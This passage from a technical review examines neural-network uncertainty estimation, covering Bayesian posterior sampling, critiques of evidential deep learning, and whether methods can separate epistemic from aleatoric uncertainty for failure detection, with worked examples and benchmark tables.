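Ensembles didn't help when Seligmann and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained transformer on text. All the members started from the same pretrained weights, and the researchers suspect that they stayed in the same region of weight space. Variational inference on the last layer was the most accurate method on text, but on product reviews it was also more overconfident than ordinary training. Ensembles were usually less confident than single networks, which improves calibration only if the single network was overconfident.

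Newer samplers are designed to sample the posterior with less computation. Several start from trained networks instead of random weights and run one chain from each, an approach called a Bayesian deep ensemble. *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles* (2025) uses a sampler that keeps a simulated particle's total energy fixed and changes its direction slightly at random. It reports speed-ups of up to ten times over the No-U-Turn Sampler, a self-tuning version of HMC, with equally good or better predictions and uncertainty estimates. It still describes sampling as considerably slower than non-Bayesian training for small networks. *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?* (2026) adapts the method to gradients from small batches, which larger datasets require.

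A sampler's speed doesn't change its target distribution. A chain that starts from a trained network begins with zero weights on the dead pixels, but if it runs long enough to reach the posterior, those weights will spread back out to match the prior.

### Likelihood is not a ranking of errors

The HMC study reports accuracy, likelihood, calibration and out-of-distribution detection, but not failure AUROC or AURC. Izmailov and colleagues compared accuracy under distribution shift, and Seligmann and colleagues measured accuracy, calibration and distance to HMC. None of these results directly shows whether a more exact posterior ranks a network's errors better.

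A higher likelihood doesn't imply a better ranking. Suppose two binary classifiers make the same four predictions, three right and one wrong.

| | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | Log-likelihood of the four labels | Failure AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.98 | −3.94 | 1 |
| Model B | 0.70, 0.70, 0.70 | 0.80 | −2.68 | 0 |

Model B has the better likelihood because it is less confident in its one error, but it is still more confident in that error than in any of its correct predictions. Such extreme cases are unlikely in practice. A Bayesian average that is five points more accurate will also leave fewer silent failures at most thresholds.

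Methods that need less computation than HMC provide indirect evidence. Seligmann and colleagues found that SWAG and dropout were clearly closer to HMC than a single trained network was, but Bernhardt and colleagues found that neither consistently beat the softmax probability at detecting failures on medical images. The two studies used different networks and data, so much more exact inference may still help. Computing failure AUROC and AURC from a set of HMC samples, on both familiar and corrupted images, would test this.

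### The Bayesian reply

The theoretical argument for exact inference assumes that the prior describes how the true function arose and the likelihood describes how the labels arose from it. The exact Bayesian prediction $p(y \mid x, D)$ is then the correct probability of each label given the input and the training data. One minus its largest value is the true chance of error, and by Chow's rule no other score gives a lower error rate at the same coverage. If an exact posterior detects errors badly, the prior or the likelihood must therefore be wrong.

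Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) also state explicitly, in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, that the spread of a network's posterior matches the real uncertainty about the function only if the inference is exact and both the prior and the likelihood are those that generated the data. To test methods against the correct posterior, they built 13 datasets with real inputs and synthetic targets, for which they could compute it. Most of the 17 methods tracked the spread of that posterior better than the expected loss of their own predictions, because their uncertainty estimates did not capture the bias in those predictions.

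The dead-pixel experiments support the reply, since changing the prior repaired much of the damage while the inference stayed the same. But the theorem helps developers only if they know the right prior, and ordinary test data provide little information about it. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* found that performance barely depended on the scale of the prior and was similar for several families of priors. Those choices matter most for inputs that differ from the training data. The dead pixels are black in the validation images too, so developers can't use validation scores to choose the prior for their weights.

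## Does evidential deep learning measure what a network does not know?

In evidential deep learning, a single network with fixed weights outputs a second-order distribution. The method needs no distribution over the weights, and therefore no prior for them and no sampling, so a prediction takes about as much computation as one from an ordinary classifier. In *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018) replace the softmax layer with outputs that they interpret as evidence, and call the resulting score epistemic uncertainty. Critics argue that the score doesn't measure a lack of knowledge, even where it ranks errors well.

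### From evidence to uncertainty

For each of $K$ classes the network outputs evidence $e_k$, which can't be negative and works like a count of observations in favour of the class. Adding one to each count gives the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, the standard distribution over probability vectors:

$$\alpha_k = e_k + 1,\qquad S=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\alpha_k,\qquad \hat p_k=\frac{\alpha_k}{S},\qquad u=\frac{K}{S}$$

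The proportions of the $\alpha_k$ set the average probability vector $\hat p$, which is the network's prediction. The total $S$ sets how tightly the distribution clusters around that average. With three classes and evidence (8, 1, 0), the parameters are (9, 2, 1) and $S$ is 12, so the uncertainty $u$ is 3/12 = 0.25.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Evidential Deep Learning and Its Applications* (2024) distinguishes four cases, depending on whether one class dominates and whether the network is certain. These numbers illustrate them:

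| Case | Evidence | Parameters | Probabilities | $u$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One class dominates, uncertain | (8, 1, 0) | (9, 2, 1) | (0.75, 0.17, 0.08) | 0.25 |
| One class dominates, certain | (89, 19, 9) | (90, 20, 10) | (0.75, 0.17, 0.08) | 0.025 |
| Balanced, uncertain | (0, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 1) | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | 1 |
| Balanced, certain | (39, 39, 39) | (40, 40, 40) | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | 0.025 |

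A softmax output can't distinguish the first row from the second, or the third from the fourth. If the evidence measured what its name suggests, the last row would describe an ambiguous image of a familiar kind, and the row above it would describe an image entirely unfamiliar to the network.

However, $u$ often adds nothing to the ranking given by the maximum probability. If all the evidence is for one class, then $1-\hat p_{\max} = u\,(K-1)/K$, so both scores put such inputs in the same order. The rankings can differ only when the network assigns evidence to more than one class.

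### Training the evidence

For an input with a one-hot label $y$ (1 for the true class and 0 for the others), the loss is

$$\sum_k (y_k-\hat p_k)^2 \;+\; \sum_k \frac{\hat p_k(1-\hat p_k)}{S+1} \;+\; \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathrm{Dir}(\tilde\alpha)\,\Vert\,\mathrm{Dir}(1,\dots,1)\big)$$

The first term is the squared error of the prediction, the second is the variance of the Dirichlet distribution, and the third is the regulariser. In $\tilde\alpha$ the parameter of the true class is reset to 1, so the regulariser penalises only evidence for wrong classes. Its weight $\lambda$ rises from 0 to 1 over the first ten epochs, because a strong penalty at the start could make the network output no evidence for anything it misclassifies.

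For the network that outputs parameters (9, 2, 1), the first two terms add up to 0.13 and the divergence is 0.27 if the first class is correct. If the second class is correct, the sum rises to 1.29 and the divergence to 2.12, because eight units of evidence support a wrong answer.

Sensoy and colleagues added the regulariser so that the total evidence would shrink to zero on examples the network cannot classify correctly. The score is therefore partly trained to signal errors, but this requires errors on the training set, and a network that fits all its training labels makes few errors there. They also note that misleading evidence can remain if there are too few counterexamples, because removing it may raise the loss elsewhere.

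"Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty" (Sensoy et al., 2018) demonstrates the method on a rotated handwritten 1. An ordinary network assigned high probability to the digit being a 2 between 60 and 100 degrees, and a 5 between 110 and 130 degrees. The evidential network's uncertainty rose sharply after about 50 degrees. The paper also reports much better results than Bayesian networks on out-of-distribution images.

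The loss does not specify how much evidence the network should output on such images, because the network never trains on them. Far from the data, the piecewise linear structure that Hein and colleagues analysed causes the same problem as before. If an output increases along the final linear piece, its evidence grows without limit and $u$ falls to zero.

### Posterior Networks and evidential regression

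The Posterior Network, which Charpentier and colleagues proposed in 2020, ties the evidence to how common similar inputs were in training. As Mucsányi and colleagues describe it, the evidence for class $c$ is

$$e_c(x) = n_c\; p(z(x)\mid c)$$

where $n_c$ is the number of training examples in the class, $z(x)$ is the network's internal representation of the input, and $p$ is a learned probability density. A density must integrate to one, so it can't be high everywhere, and the evidence falls as $z(x)$ moves away from the training examples. This protects against unfamiliar images only if the network represents them differently from familiar ones.

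In the same year, Amini and colleagues extended the evidential approach to regression. For each input, deep evidential regression outputs four numbers, $\gamma$, $\nu$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. They define a Normal-Inverse-Gamma distribution, which is a distribution over the mean $\mu$ and the variance $\sigma^2$ of the target:

$$\sigma^2\sim\text{Inverse-Gamma}(\alpha,\beta),\qquad \mu\sim\mathcal N(\gamma,\ \sigma^2/\nu)$$

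The prediction is $\gamma$. The method uses the expected noise, $\beta/(\alpha-1)$, as the aleatoric uncertainty and the variance of the mean, $\beta/(\nu(\alpha-1))$, as the epistemic uncertainty. The parameter $\nu$ works like the number of observations behind the mean. The loss is the negative log-likelihood of the target plus a regulariser, $\lambda\,|y-\gamma|\,(2\nu+\alpha)$, which lowers the evidence where the prediction is far off.

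### One label per input is not enough

The theoretical objection to these methods concerns what a network can learn from labels. Suppose one box contains only fair coins, and another contains equal numbers of two-headed and two-tailed coins. If we toss every coin once, about half the tosses from each box come up heads. The results have the same distribution for both boxes, so no loss function can use them to distinguish the boxes. Two tosses per coin would be enough, because the two results agree half the time in the first box and always in the second.

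An ordinary training set has one label per image. These labels determine the average probability vector for a kind of image but not a distribution over such vectors. Bengs and colleagues made this argument against evidential training in 2022.

On their own, two losses that Sensoy and colleagues considered for evidential deep learning do not train the total evidence to reflect what a network does not know. One averages the class probabilities over the Dirichlet distribution before taking the logarithm. It simplifies to $-\log \hat p_y$, which does not depend on the total evidence. The parameters (9, 2, 1) and (90, 20, 10) therefore both have a loss of 0.288 if the first class is correct, although their uncertainties differ by a factor of ten. The other, the squared loss, is always lower when there is more evidence for the same probabilities (0.128 for the first set of parameters and 0.101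 for the second). Without the regulariser, the total evidence that minimises the squared loss would be infinite, even for an input that the network saw once.

Collecting many labels per image would not fully solve this. Labels from fifty people give a fairly accurate estimate of one probability vector, but they don't show how much the network has yet to learn about the image. *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2023) generalises the objection. An ordinary log loss rewards a network for reporting its true probabilities, but no loss seems to reward it in the same way for reporting its true epistemic uncertainty.

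### The regulariser sets the scale, and sometimes the order

If the labels don't determine the total evidence, something else in the training must. Jiménez and colleagues summarise the papers by Bengs and colleagues (2022), Meinert and colleagues (2023) and Jürgens and colleagues (2024) as showing that regularisation tightly controls the epistemic estimates, which are therefore meaningful only relative to one another. (These critiques are not fully independent, since several of their authors have worked together.)

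A failure detector needs only the relative values, but changing the regulariser can also change their order. Suppose there are two classes, and the network can't tell apart the inputs within a group but can choose the evidence for each group freely. The table gives the $u$ that minimises the expected loss of Sensoy and colleagues.

| Share of labels in the first class | 100% | 90% | 70% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
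| $u$ with $\lambda = 1$ | 0 | 0.31 | 0.70 | 0.89 |
| $u$ with $\lambda = 0.001$ | 0 | 0.011 | 0.005 | 0.004 |

With $\lambda=1$, the uncertainty rises with the ambiguity of the labels. With $\lambda=0.001$, the evenly split group gets a lower uncertainty than the group with 90% of its labels in one class. The variance term causes this reversal because it is largest for evenly split probabilities. Extra evidence therefore reduces the loss most there, and a weak regulariser does little to limit the evidence.

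The maximum probability stays in the right order in both rows. For the last three groups, it is about 0.84, 0.65 and 0.50 with the strong regulariser, and 0.90, 0.70 and 0.50 with the weak one. The strong regulariser therefore gives a more sensible $u$ but less accurate probabilities.

Developers use weights this far apart in practice. Mucsányi and colleagues kept $\lambda=1$ on CIFAR-10 but reduced it to 0.001 on ImageNet. The larger weight had prevented the network from learning on ImageNet because the size of the penalty depends on the number of classes. The two-class table doesn't show how $u$ behaves with 1,000 classes, but it does show why the choice of $\lambda$ matters.

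In evidential regression, the problem is easier to see. The likelihood of a target depends on $\gamma$, $\alpha$ and the combination $\beta(1+\nu)/\nu$, so the network outputs four numbers but the data constrain only three. With $\alpha=2$, these settings predict exactly the same distribution of targets:

| $\nu$ | $\beta$ | "Aleatoric" variance | "Epistemic" variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
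| 10 | 1.82 | 1.82 | 0.18 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 1.82 | 2 |

Any set of targets fits all three rows equally well. The regulariser penalises a large $\nu$, so it favours the last row, where nearly all the uncertainty counts as epistemic. A smaller positive $\lambda$ weakens this preference but doesn't reverse it. In practice, the split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty may also depend on when training stops. The total variance is the same in every row, so a detector that uses it avoids this particular problem.

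### Unlimited data need not remove the uncertainty

Epistemic uncertainty should fall as a network sees more relevant data. For an input that always has the same label, a Bayesian who starts with parameters (1, 1, 1) and sees ten labels ends with $S=13$ and $u=0.23$. After 10,000 labels, $u$ is 0.0003.

In *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (2024), Shen and colleagues put many evidential losses into one form, which Chun and colleagues restate. Each label $y$ has a fixed target, a Dirichlet distribution with a chosen amount of evidence $m$ for class $y$ and none for the others. Training then minimises the divergence between the network's output and the target. In one common version, where the divergence runs from the output to the target, the best output for an input with label probabilities $\eta$ has a simple solution:

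$$\alpha_k = 1 + m\,\eta_k,\qquad S = K+m$$

This follows because the logarithm of a Dirichlet density is linear in its parameters, so averaging the divergence over labels amounts to averaging the targets. The number of training examples does not appear in the result. With three classes and $m=100$, the uncertainty $u$ is 3/103 = 0.029 whether there are a hundred examples or a billion. An input that always has one label and an input whose labels are split evenly between two classes also have the same $u$, so $u$ couldn't rank them, although their maximum probabilities would be 0.98 and 0.50 respectively.

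The Posterior Network's loss is an example. It subtracts $\lambda$ times the entropy of the Dirichlet distribution from the expected log loss, which is equivalent to setting $m=1/\lambda$. Multiplying the density by the class size $n_c$ was meant to make the evidence grow with the data. But the network also learns its internal representation, and it can lower the density by spreading the training examples further apart until the evidence returns to the level that minimizes the loss.

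These calculations assume that the network minimises its expected loss on familiar inputs. Real networks may not reach that minimum, and the evidence they output for unfamiliar inputs depends on how they generalise. An evidential score may therefore still fall as the training set grows, but minimising the expected loss does not guarantee that it will.

### How well do the scores rank errors?

Despite these objections, the method of Sensoy and colleagues and the Posterior Network had the best failure AUROC in the ImageNet benchmark by Mucsányi and colleagues. They also did well when the test set included corrupted images.

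The evidential methods produced less accurate classifiers, however, and lost their advantage when Mucsányi and colleagues required similar accuracy. They also did worse on the abstention test, where accuracy affects the score. On this evidence, a developer who wants fewer silent failures has little reason to prefer them.

The benchmark also doesn't show that the total evidence produced the good ranking. It counted only the best of fourteen ways of computing a score, which included the maximum probability and the entropy as well as $u$, so an evidential network's good result may come from its average probabilities.

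On CIFAR-10, the evidential score had a strong rank correlation with bias, measured as the distance between the network's central prediction and the distribution of human labels. This suggests that the score can contain information about errors that ensemble disagreement misses. Members of an ensemble can share a bias without disagreeing, whereas the evidential loss directly penalises evidence for wrong labels. But on ImageNet, most methods' scores had a rank correlation with bias of 0.8 or more, so this isn't a clear advantage of evidential training.

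The evidential network also stands out on the Pareto gap, a metric in the study by Paplhám and colleagues. The gap measures how far a method falls short of the best achievable trade-offs between coverage, risk and regret when it ranks inputs by a weighted sum of its aleatoric and epistemic estimates. The best possible score is 0, and a random ordering scores 1.

| Dataset | Evidential network | Posterior Network | Median method |
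|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | 0.06 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Plankton | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| Tree species (Treeversity#1) | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Benthic (seabed images) | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Apparent age of faces (APPA-REAL) | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.27 |

On CIFAR-10H, the evidential network's gap was less than half that of the next best method, SWAG, at 0.13. This doesn't show that the network separated the two kinds of uncertainty well, because true risk and regret put the images in almost the same order, so one good score is enough. The best weighted sum of the network's two estimates had a gap only 2% smaller than the better one alone.

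The lead also didn't hold across the other datasets. The evidential network ranked first on one set of tree photographs and tied for first on plankton, both by small margins, but it was slightly worse than the median on Benthic and APPA-REAL. The Posterior Network had the smallest gap on faces but was worse than the median on the other four datasets in the table. The CIFAR-10H networks trained on one label per image, while the others trained on the distribution of people's answers, so either the dataset or the training labels could explain the difference.

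The Pareto gap also divides each method's risk and regret by its own averages, so, like normalised AURC, it doesn't penalise a network for making more errors.

### Newer evidential methods

Supporters of the approach have mostly responded with new versions. Chun and colleagues list several that address specific weaknesses:

- R-EDL relaxes the loss and the fixed prior of one count per class. With 1,000 classes, that prior means the network needs about 9,000 units of evidence to give one class a probability of 0.9, compared with 80 units for ten classes.
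- DAEDL includes the density of the network's internal features in the prediction, because standard evidential training doesn't reflect how far a test input is from the training data.
- IB-EDL limits how much information the network uses, in order to reduce overconfidence, and extends the method to language models.

Evidential deep learning originally used a ReLU output, which has no gradient where the evidence is zero, so a network can't learn from an example if it outputs no evidence for it. Newer versions use smooth functions that stay positive. Chun and colleagues fit an evidential output to networks that were already trained.

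Better optimisation and a more flexible prior can improve the predictions, but they do not add information about a second-order distribution to the labels. Feature density responds more directly to the critique because it gives the evidence a source other than the labels. *Ensemble-Based Dirichlet Modeling for Predictive Uncertainty and Selective Classification* (2026) adds another source by combining Dirichlet distributions with ensembles. Comparing several predictions for the same input gives information about how much training runs vary, but it does not reveal errors that the members share.

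### A useful score with a misleading name

A score can detect failures without measuring epistemic uncertainty. By Chow's rule, a detector should reject the inputs with the highest chance of error, whatever the reason. In the two-class example with $\lambda=1$, the supposedly epistemic score ranks groups of inputs by label ambiguity, which is aleatoric uncertainty. This makes it a good failure detector on familiar inputs of this kind, but the maximum probability gives the same ranking, so the evidence does not improve detection there.

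The name can mislead people who act on it. A clinic might see $u=0.89$ on a certain kind of scan, conclude that the network was trained on too few of them, and pay for thousands more labels. If experts remain evenly split on those scans, the new labels will leave the best-fitting $u$ at 0.89, and the clinic would have done better to order a sharper scan.

A developer can test the practical claim without settling the theoretical one by making two comparisons. Comparing $u$ with the maximum probability of the same evidential network shows whether the total evidence improves the ranking. The second comparison is with an ordinary softmax network of equal accuracy, where the advantage of evidential networks disappeared on ImageNet.

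## Can the estimators tell epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty?

Ensembles, dropout and Bayesian approximations also give every input an aleatoric and an epistemic score, usually through the entropy decomposition. The split is useful only if the two scores measure different things. Mucsányi and colleagues tested this on ImageNet by computing the rank correlation between the two scores across images. It was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve methods with a second-order distribution. On CIFAR-10 it was at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve. The alternative Bregman decomposition gave similarly high correlations, and adding epistemic uncertainty to the dataset barely lowered them. Mucsányi and colleagues conclude that the two scores mostly capture the same uncertainty and that no existing method separates the two kinds.

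### Two scores from one set of predictions

The entropy decomposition computes the epistemic and aleatoric scores from the same probability vectors, and the softmax function makes the two scores depend on each other. Suppose an ensemble has two members and two classes, and the members' logit gaps (the first class's logit minus the second's) differ by exactly 2 on every input.

| Average logit gap | 0 | 2 | 4 |
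|---|---|---|---|
| The members' probabilities for the first class | 0.27, 0.73 | 0.73, 0.95 | 0.95, 0.99 |
| Aleatoric score, in nats | 0.582 | 0.387 | 0.116 |
| Epistemic score, in nats | 0.111 | 0.050 | 0.009 |

The members' logits disagree equally on all three inputs. But softmax compresses differences near 0 and 1, so the epistemic score falls more than tenfold as the predictions become more confident, and the aleatoric score also falls. If confidence varies a lot between images but disagreement in the logits does not, both scores rank the images by confidence.

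The aleatoric score also depends on what the model has learned. The true aleatoric uncertainty of an input is the entropy of its true label distribution, but the estimate averages the entropy over the distributions that remain plausible under the model. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) point out in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that this average is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true value. If a model has learned nothing about a two-class label and gives equal weight to every probability between 0 and 1, the score is exactly 0.5 nats, although the true aleatoric uncertainty could be anything from 0 to 0.693 nats.

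They also object to mutual information as the epistemic score. One of their axioms requires epistemic uncertainty to be largest under complete ignorance, where mutual information is 0.693 − 0.5 = 0.193 nats. When the possible probabilities are narrowed to exactly 0 or exactly 1, it is 0.693 nats, more than three times as much.

Researchers who define epistemic uncertainty as disagreement reject the axiom, and Kirchhof and colleagues point to a public discussion between the two sides. Another objection is harder to dismiss. The aleatoric score and the total have the same maximum, so if every member splits its probability evenly over the classes, the epistemic score has to be zero. A scan can be unreadable and also show a disease that was missing from the training data, but the formula can't give it a high score for both. (This effect lowers the correlation between the scores, so it doesn't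 explain the ImageNet result.)

### Changing the noise and the training data

A high correlation doesn't show which of the two scores is wrong. Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo Mori (2022), in *A Deeper Look into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement*, checked the scores against known noise. They trained networks on 1,000 points from a curve between $x=0$ and $x=10$, with noise that grows with $x$, and collected predictions up to $x=15$. The spread of the noise at $x=15$ is about 1.5 times its spread at $x=10$, so a good aleatoric estimate should keep rising. A single ordinary network's estimate kept rising, but the estimates from ensembles and Flipout, a form of variational inference, went flat where the training data ended.

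Dropout overestimated epistemic uncertainty within the training range. The ensemble's epistemic uncertainty stayed low outside that range under the usual loss, but rose under a modified loss that gives noisier examples more weight. On photographs of faces with ambiguous emotions, Flipout's epistemic uncertainty was close to zero for every example examined. Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo Mori rate ensembles best overall, although for faces they base this on a visual comparison of five images.

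In the curve experiment, the inputs beyond $x=10$ are both noisier and less familiar. de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, changed one thing at a time. They first trained networks on between 1% and 100% of the training data, which should change only the epistemic uncertainty. Then they used all the data but shuffled the labels of between 0% and 100% of the examples, which should change mainly the aleatoric uncertainty. The increase in the error rate served as a stand-in for the true change in uncertainty. Their disentanglement error combines four correlations:

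$$\text{UDE}=\tfrac14\Big(|1-r_{a,\text{noise}}|+|1-r_{e,\text{size}}|+|r_{a,\text{size}}|+|r_{e,\text{noise}}|\Big)$$

Here $r_{a,\text{noise}}$ is the correlation between the average aleatoric score and the error rate as the label noise changes, and the other three correlations are defined the same way. A perfect method scores 0. A method that reports total uncertainty as both its aleatoric and its epistemic score has four correlations near 1, so it scores about 0.5.

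With the entropy decomposition, the average error over four datasets ranged from 0.363 for Flipout to 0.460 for dropout, with deep ensembles at 0.434. Having the network predict a variance for each logit instead gave errors between 0.507 and 0.729, no better than using total uncertainty for both estimates. Because the metric uses only correlations, Flipout can do well even with epistemic scores as small as its near-zero ones on faces, provided they move in the right direction.

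The entropy decomposition failed mainly because the aleatoric score changed with the amount of training data. On CIFAR-10, this score rose as the dataset grew. One likely reason is that networks memorise small datasets and become overconfident, which lowers the entropy of their predictions.

On ImageNet, de Jong and colleagues trained an ensemble of three networks from random weights.

| Correlation with the error rate (absolute value) | Less training data | More label noise |
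|---|---|---|
| Epistemic score | 0.974 | 0.015 |
| Aleatoric score | 0.947 | 0.999 |

The epistemic score responded strongly to missing data but barely to label noise, as it should. The aleatoric score responded to both. These correlations come from one run with only four dataset sizes and four noise levels, although tests on CIFAR-10 suggested that four levels give a reasonable estimate.

This doesn't contradict the high correlations that Mucsányi and colleagues found, because they compared individual images under one trained model, while de Jong and colleagues averaged each score over a test set and compared models trained under different conditions. A failure detector has to rank individual inputs, and de Jong and colleagues acknowledge that good results on averages don't guarantee good scores for single inputs.

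They also suggest that pretraining may matter. When they fine-tuned three networks on CIFAR-10 from the same ImageNet weights, the epistemic scores were tiny and the disentanglement error was 0.545, compared with 0.332 for networks trained from random weights. Mucsányi and colleagues used pretrained networks on ImageNet, but they trained their CIFAR-10 networks from random weights and found even higher correlations between the scores, so pretraining can't be the whole explanation.

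### How strongly are the true quantities correlated?

The main defence of the estimators is that epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty do occur together. De Jong and colleagues prove that if the true quantities are correlated, accurate estimates of them must be correlated too. One reason to expect the true quantities to be correlated is that noisier data are less informative. The average of $n$ measurements with noise variance $\sigma^2$ has variance $\sigma^2/n$, so with ten measurements each, a quantity with noise variance 4 has epistemic variance 0.4, and one with noise variance 1 has epistemic variance 0.1. Another reason, from Mucsányi and colleagues, is that ambiguous images are relatively rare in ImageNet, so networks also have higher epistemic uncertainty about them.

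How much correlation is unavoidable? Three estimates are available, and they differ widely.

| Data | Aleatoric quantity | Epistemic quantity | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (Mucsányi and colleagues) | Entropy of people's labels | Disagreement among a model's predictions | At most 0.45 |
| CIFAR-10H (Paplhám and colleagues) | Bayes risk, from people's labels | Regret, from people's labels | 0.87 |
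| Tasks with synthetic targets (Wizgall and colleagues) | Known noise variance | Variance of the correct posterior | 0.42 |

The ImageNet figure is not a true upper limit, because it relies on a model's estimate of epistemic uncertainty. Disagreement leaves out errors that all the predictions share, and estimation noise tends to lower a correlation. Nearly all methods' uncertainty scores correlated at only 0.37 to 0.46 with the entropy of people's labels, so it isn't surprising that disagreement also stayed below 0.45.

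The CIFAR-10H figure may be too high for the opposite reason, since the Bayes risk and the regret are both computed from the same fifty or so votes per image. Suppose a network gives "cat" a probability of 0.999. If all fifty people also choose "cat", the Bayes risk is zero under log loss and the regret is 0.001 nats. If one of them clicks "dog" by mistake, the Bayes risk rises to 0.098 and the regret to 0.041. But careless clicks are unlikely to explain all of the correlation, because networks also tend to make mistakes on the images that people find ambiguous. On the other image datasets that Paplhám and colleagues tested, the correlation was at most 0.62.

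The 0.42 comes from tasks where the noise and the posterior are known exactly, so it involves no annotators. The figure still depends on how epistemic uncertainty is defined. If the definition also includes the predictor's distance from the posterior mean, the published figures imply correlations of only about 0.14 to 0.30.

The criticism is therefore weakest on CIFAR-10, where the estimates correlate at 0.93 or more, not far above the correlation of 0.87 between the true quantities. It is stronger on ImageNet, where the estimates correlate at 0.78, well above the best available estimate of the true correlation. On the synthetic tasks, its strength depends on the method. The two scores from a deep ensemble correlated at 0.36, slightly less than the noise and the posterior variance did. For NGBoost-NIG, a tree-based method, they correlated at 1.00, so its epistemic score added nothing to the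 ranking. Wizgall and colleagues conclude that, with posterior variance as the target, the excess correlation is less severe than earlier work suggested. They also found that methods with little excess correlation weren't necessarily accurate.

### The Pareto gap

The Pareto gap, the metric on which the evidential network did well on CIFAR-10H, can show whether separate estimates of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty improve decisions. The optimal rule for limiting both risk and regret uses a weighted sum of the two true uncertainties. Varying the rule's weight and threshold traces a surface of the best possible combinations of coverage, risk and regret.

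Applying the same procedure to a method's two estimates gives the combinations the method can reach. For each point on the best surface, Paplhám and colleagues find the nearest point the method can reach and measure the distance, counting only the quantities in which the method is worse. The Pareto gap is the average of these distances, scaled so that 0 is optimal and 1 corresponds to a random ordering. A method can have a small gap even if its two estimates are highly correlated, as long as combining them produces the right rankings.

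True risk and regret ranked the inputs similarly on most of the other datasets, as they did on CIFAR-10H, so the gap on those datasets can't show whether a method separates the two kinds of uncertainty. The exceptions were Pig and Treeversity#6. For networks trained on the full distribution of people's labels, the correlation between risk and regret was only 0.50 on Pig and 0.52 on Treeversity#6.

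| Dataset | Pareto gap of the best weighted sum | Improvement over the better single score |
|---|---|---|
| Pig | 0.40 | 4% |
| Treeversity#6 | 0.28 | 9% |

These are medians over the methods. The second estimate barely helped, even though Paplhám and colleagues chose the weights and thresholds on the test set, which favours the combination. The remaining gaps were far from zero, so a better pair of estimates could have reduced them considerably. This is stronger evidence against the estimators than their correlation, because here the true quantities were clearly different and separate estimates could have helped. But it comes from two image datasets, with one network architecture on each.

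### Regression tasks with a known answer

Wizgall and colleagues compared the estimates directly with the correct values. They generated the targets for their 13 datasets from functions drawn from a known prior. Combining the datasets with three kinds of prior, four kinds of noise and two patterns of missing training data gave 312 tasks, each repeated with ten random seeds.

They define the true epistemic uncertainty as the expected excess loss of the prediction over the functions that are still plausible after the training data. For squared error this is

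$$\text{EU}(x)=\mathrm{Var}\big[f(x)\mid D\big]+\big(\mathbb{E}[f(x)\mid D]-\hat y(x)\big)^2$$

where $D$ is the training data and $\hat y(x)$ is the prediction. The first term is the spread of the plausible functions. The second measures how far the prediction is from their mean, so it also captures errors that a whole ensemble shares. Regret against the one true function would behave differently, because it is zero wherever a network happens to be right, even if it had no data there and was merely lucky.

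The 17 methods included neural networks, Gaussian processes and tree ensembles. The estimates' rank correlation with the true values ranged from 0.16 to 0.69 for epistemic uncertainty and from 0.42 to 0.86 for aleatoric uncertainty. The Variational Latent Gaussian Process (VLGP) and SNGP-Het, a neural network with an approximate Gaussian process as its output layer, were best on both. The two worst were evidential regression and DEUP, which estimates epistemic uncertainty by predicting the network's errors.

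Methods did somewhat better when the prior resembled their own assumptions, which could have favoured the Gaussian processes. But the best and worst methods were the same under all three priors. The neural networks used for the priors were small, so their functions may have been smoother than a large network's. No task involved classification.

Wizgall and colleagues also tested whether out-of-distribution detection is a good substitute for this comparison. They trained the methods on white-wine data and used the epistemic scores to separate red wines from held-out white wines. Most red wines are far from the training data, so the team repeated the test with red and white wines at matched distances from that data.

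| AUROC for detecting red wine | All wines | Matched distances |
|---|---|---|
| VLGP | 0.979 | 0.534 |
| SNGP-Het | 0.976 | 0.547 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.968 | 0.666 |
| Evidential regression | 0.482 | 0.569 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.982 | 0.537 |

On all wines, the methods ranked much as they had on the main benchmark, but this agreement disappeared when distances were matched. Deep ensembles were then the best of the 17 methods because their members disagreed more on red wines. The two best methods from the benchmark were only slightly better than guessing, so a developer who chose VLGP after the first test would have had almost no protection against the second kind of shift. The red wines were still recognisable, since a classifier trained to tell red from white reached 0.954.

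### Pairing two specialised scores

If one set of predictions can't provide two separate scores, a developer can take them from different sources. Mucsányi and colleagues suggest using Mahalanobis distance for epistemic uncertainty and the entropy of an ordinary softmax output for aleatoric uncertainty. On ImageNet, the rank correlation between the two scores was only 0.15. The distance score was also unrelated to how much people disagreed about the label. An epistemic score should have this property if label ambiguity and the model's lack of knowledge are independent.

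But a low correlation is easy to get, since random scores would have zero correlation with softmax entropy. The distance score's advantage at detecting the corruptions it had trained on also disappeared at the next severity level. DDU, which similarly combines a feature density with softmax entropy, was the worst of the 18 methods at this task.

A correlation of 0.15 may even be too low, because if networks have more epistemic uncertainty about ambiguous images, an accurate epistemic score should be somewhat higher on them. The pairing is promising for a developer who knows what kind of shift to expect and has examples of it, but no one has shown that it measures epistemic uncertainty in general.

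### What a failure detector loses

Separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty better would not by itself improve an error detector that uses total uncertainty, because Chow's rule depends only on the total expected loss. If an estimator wrongly counts 0.1 nats of epistemic uncertainty as aleatoric, the total and the decision stay the same.

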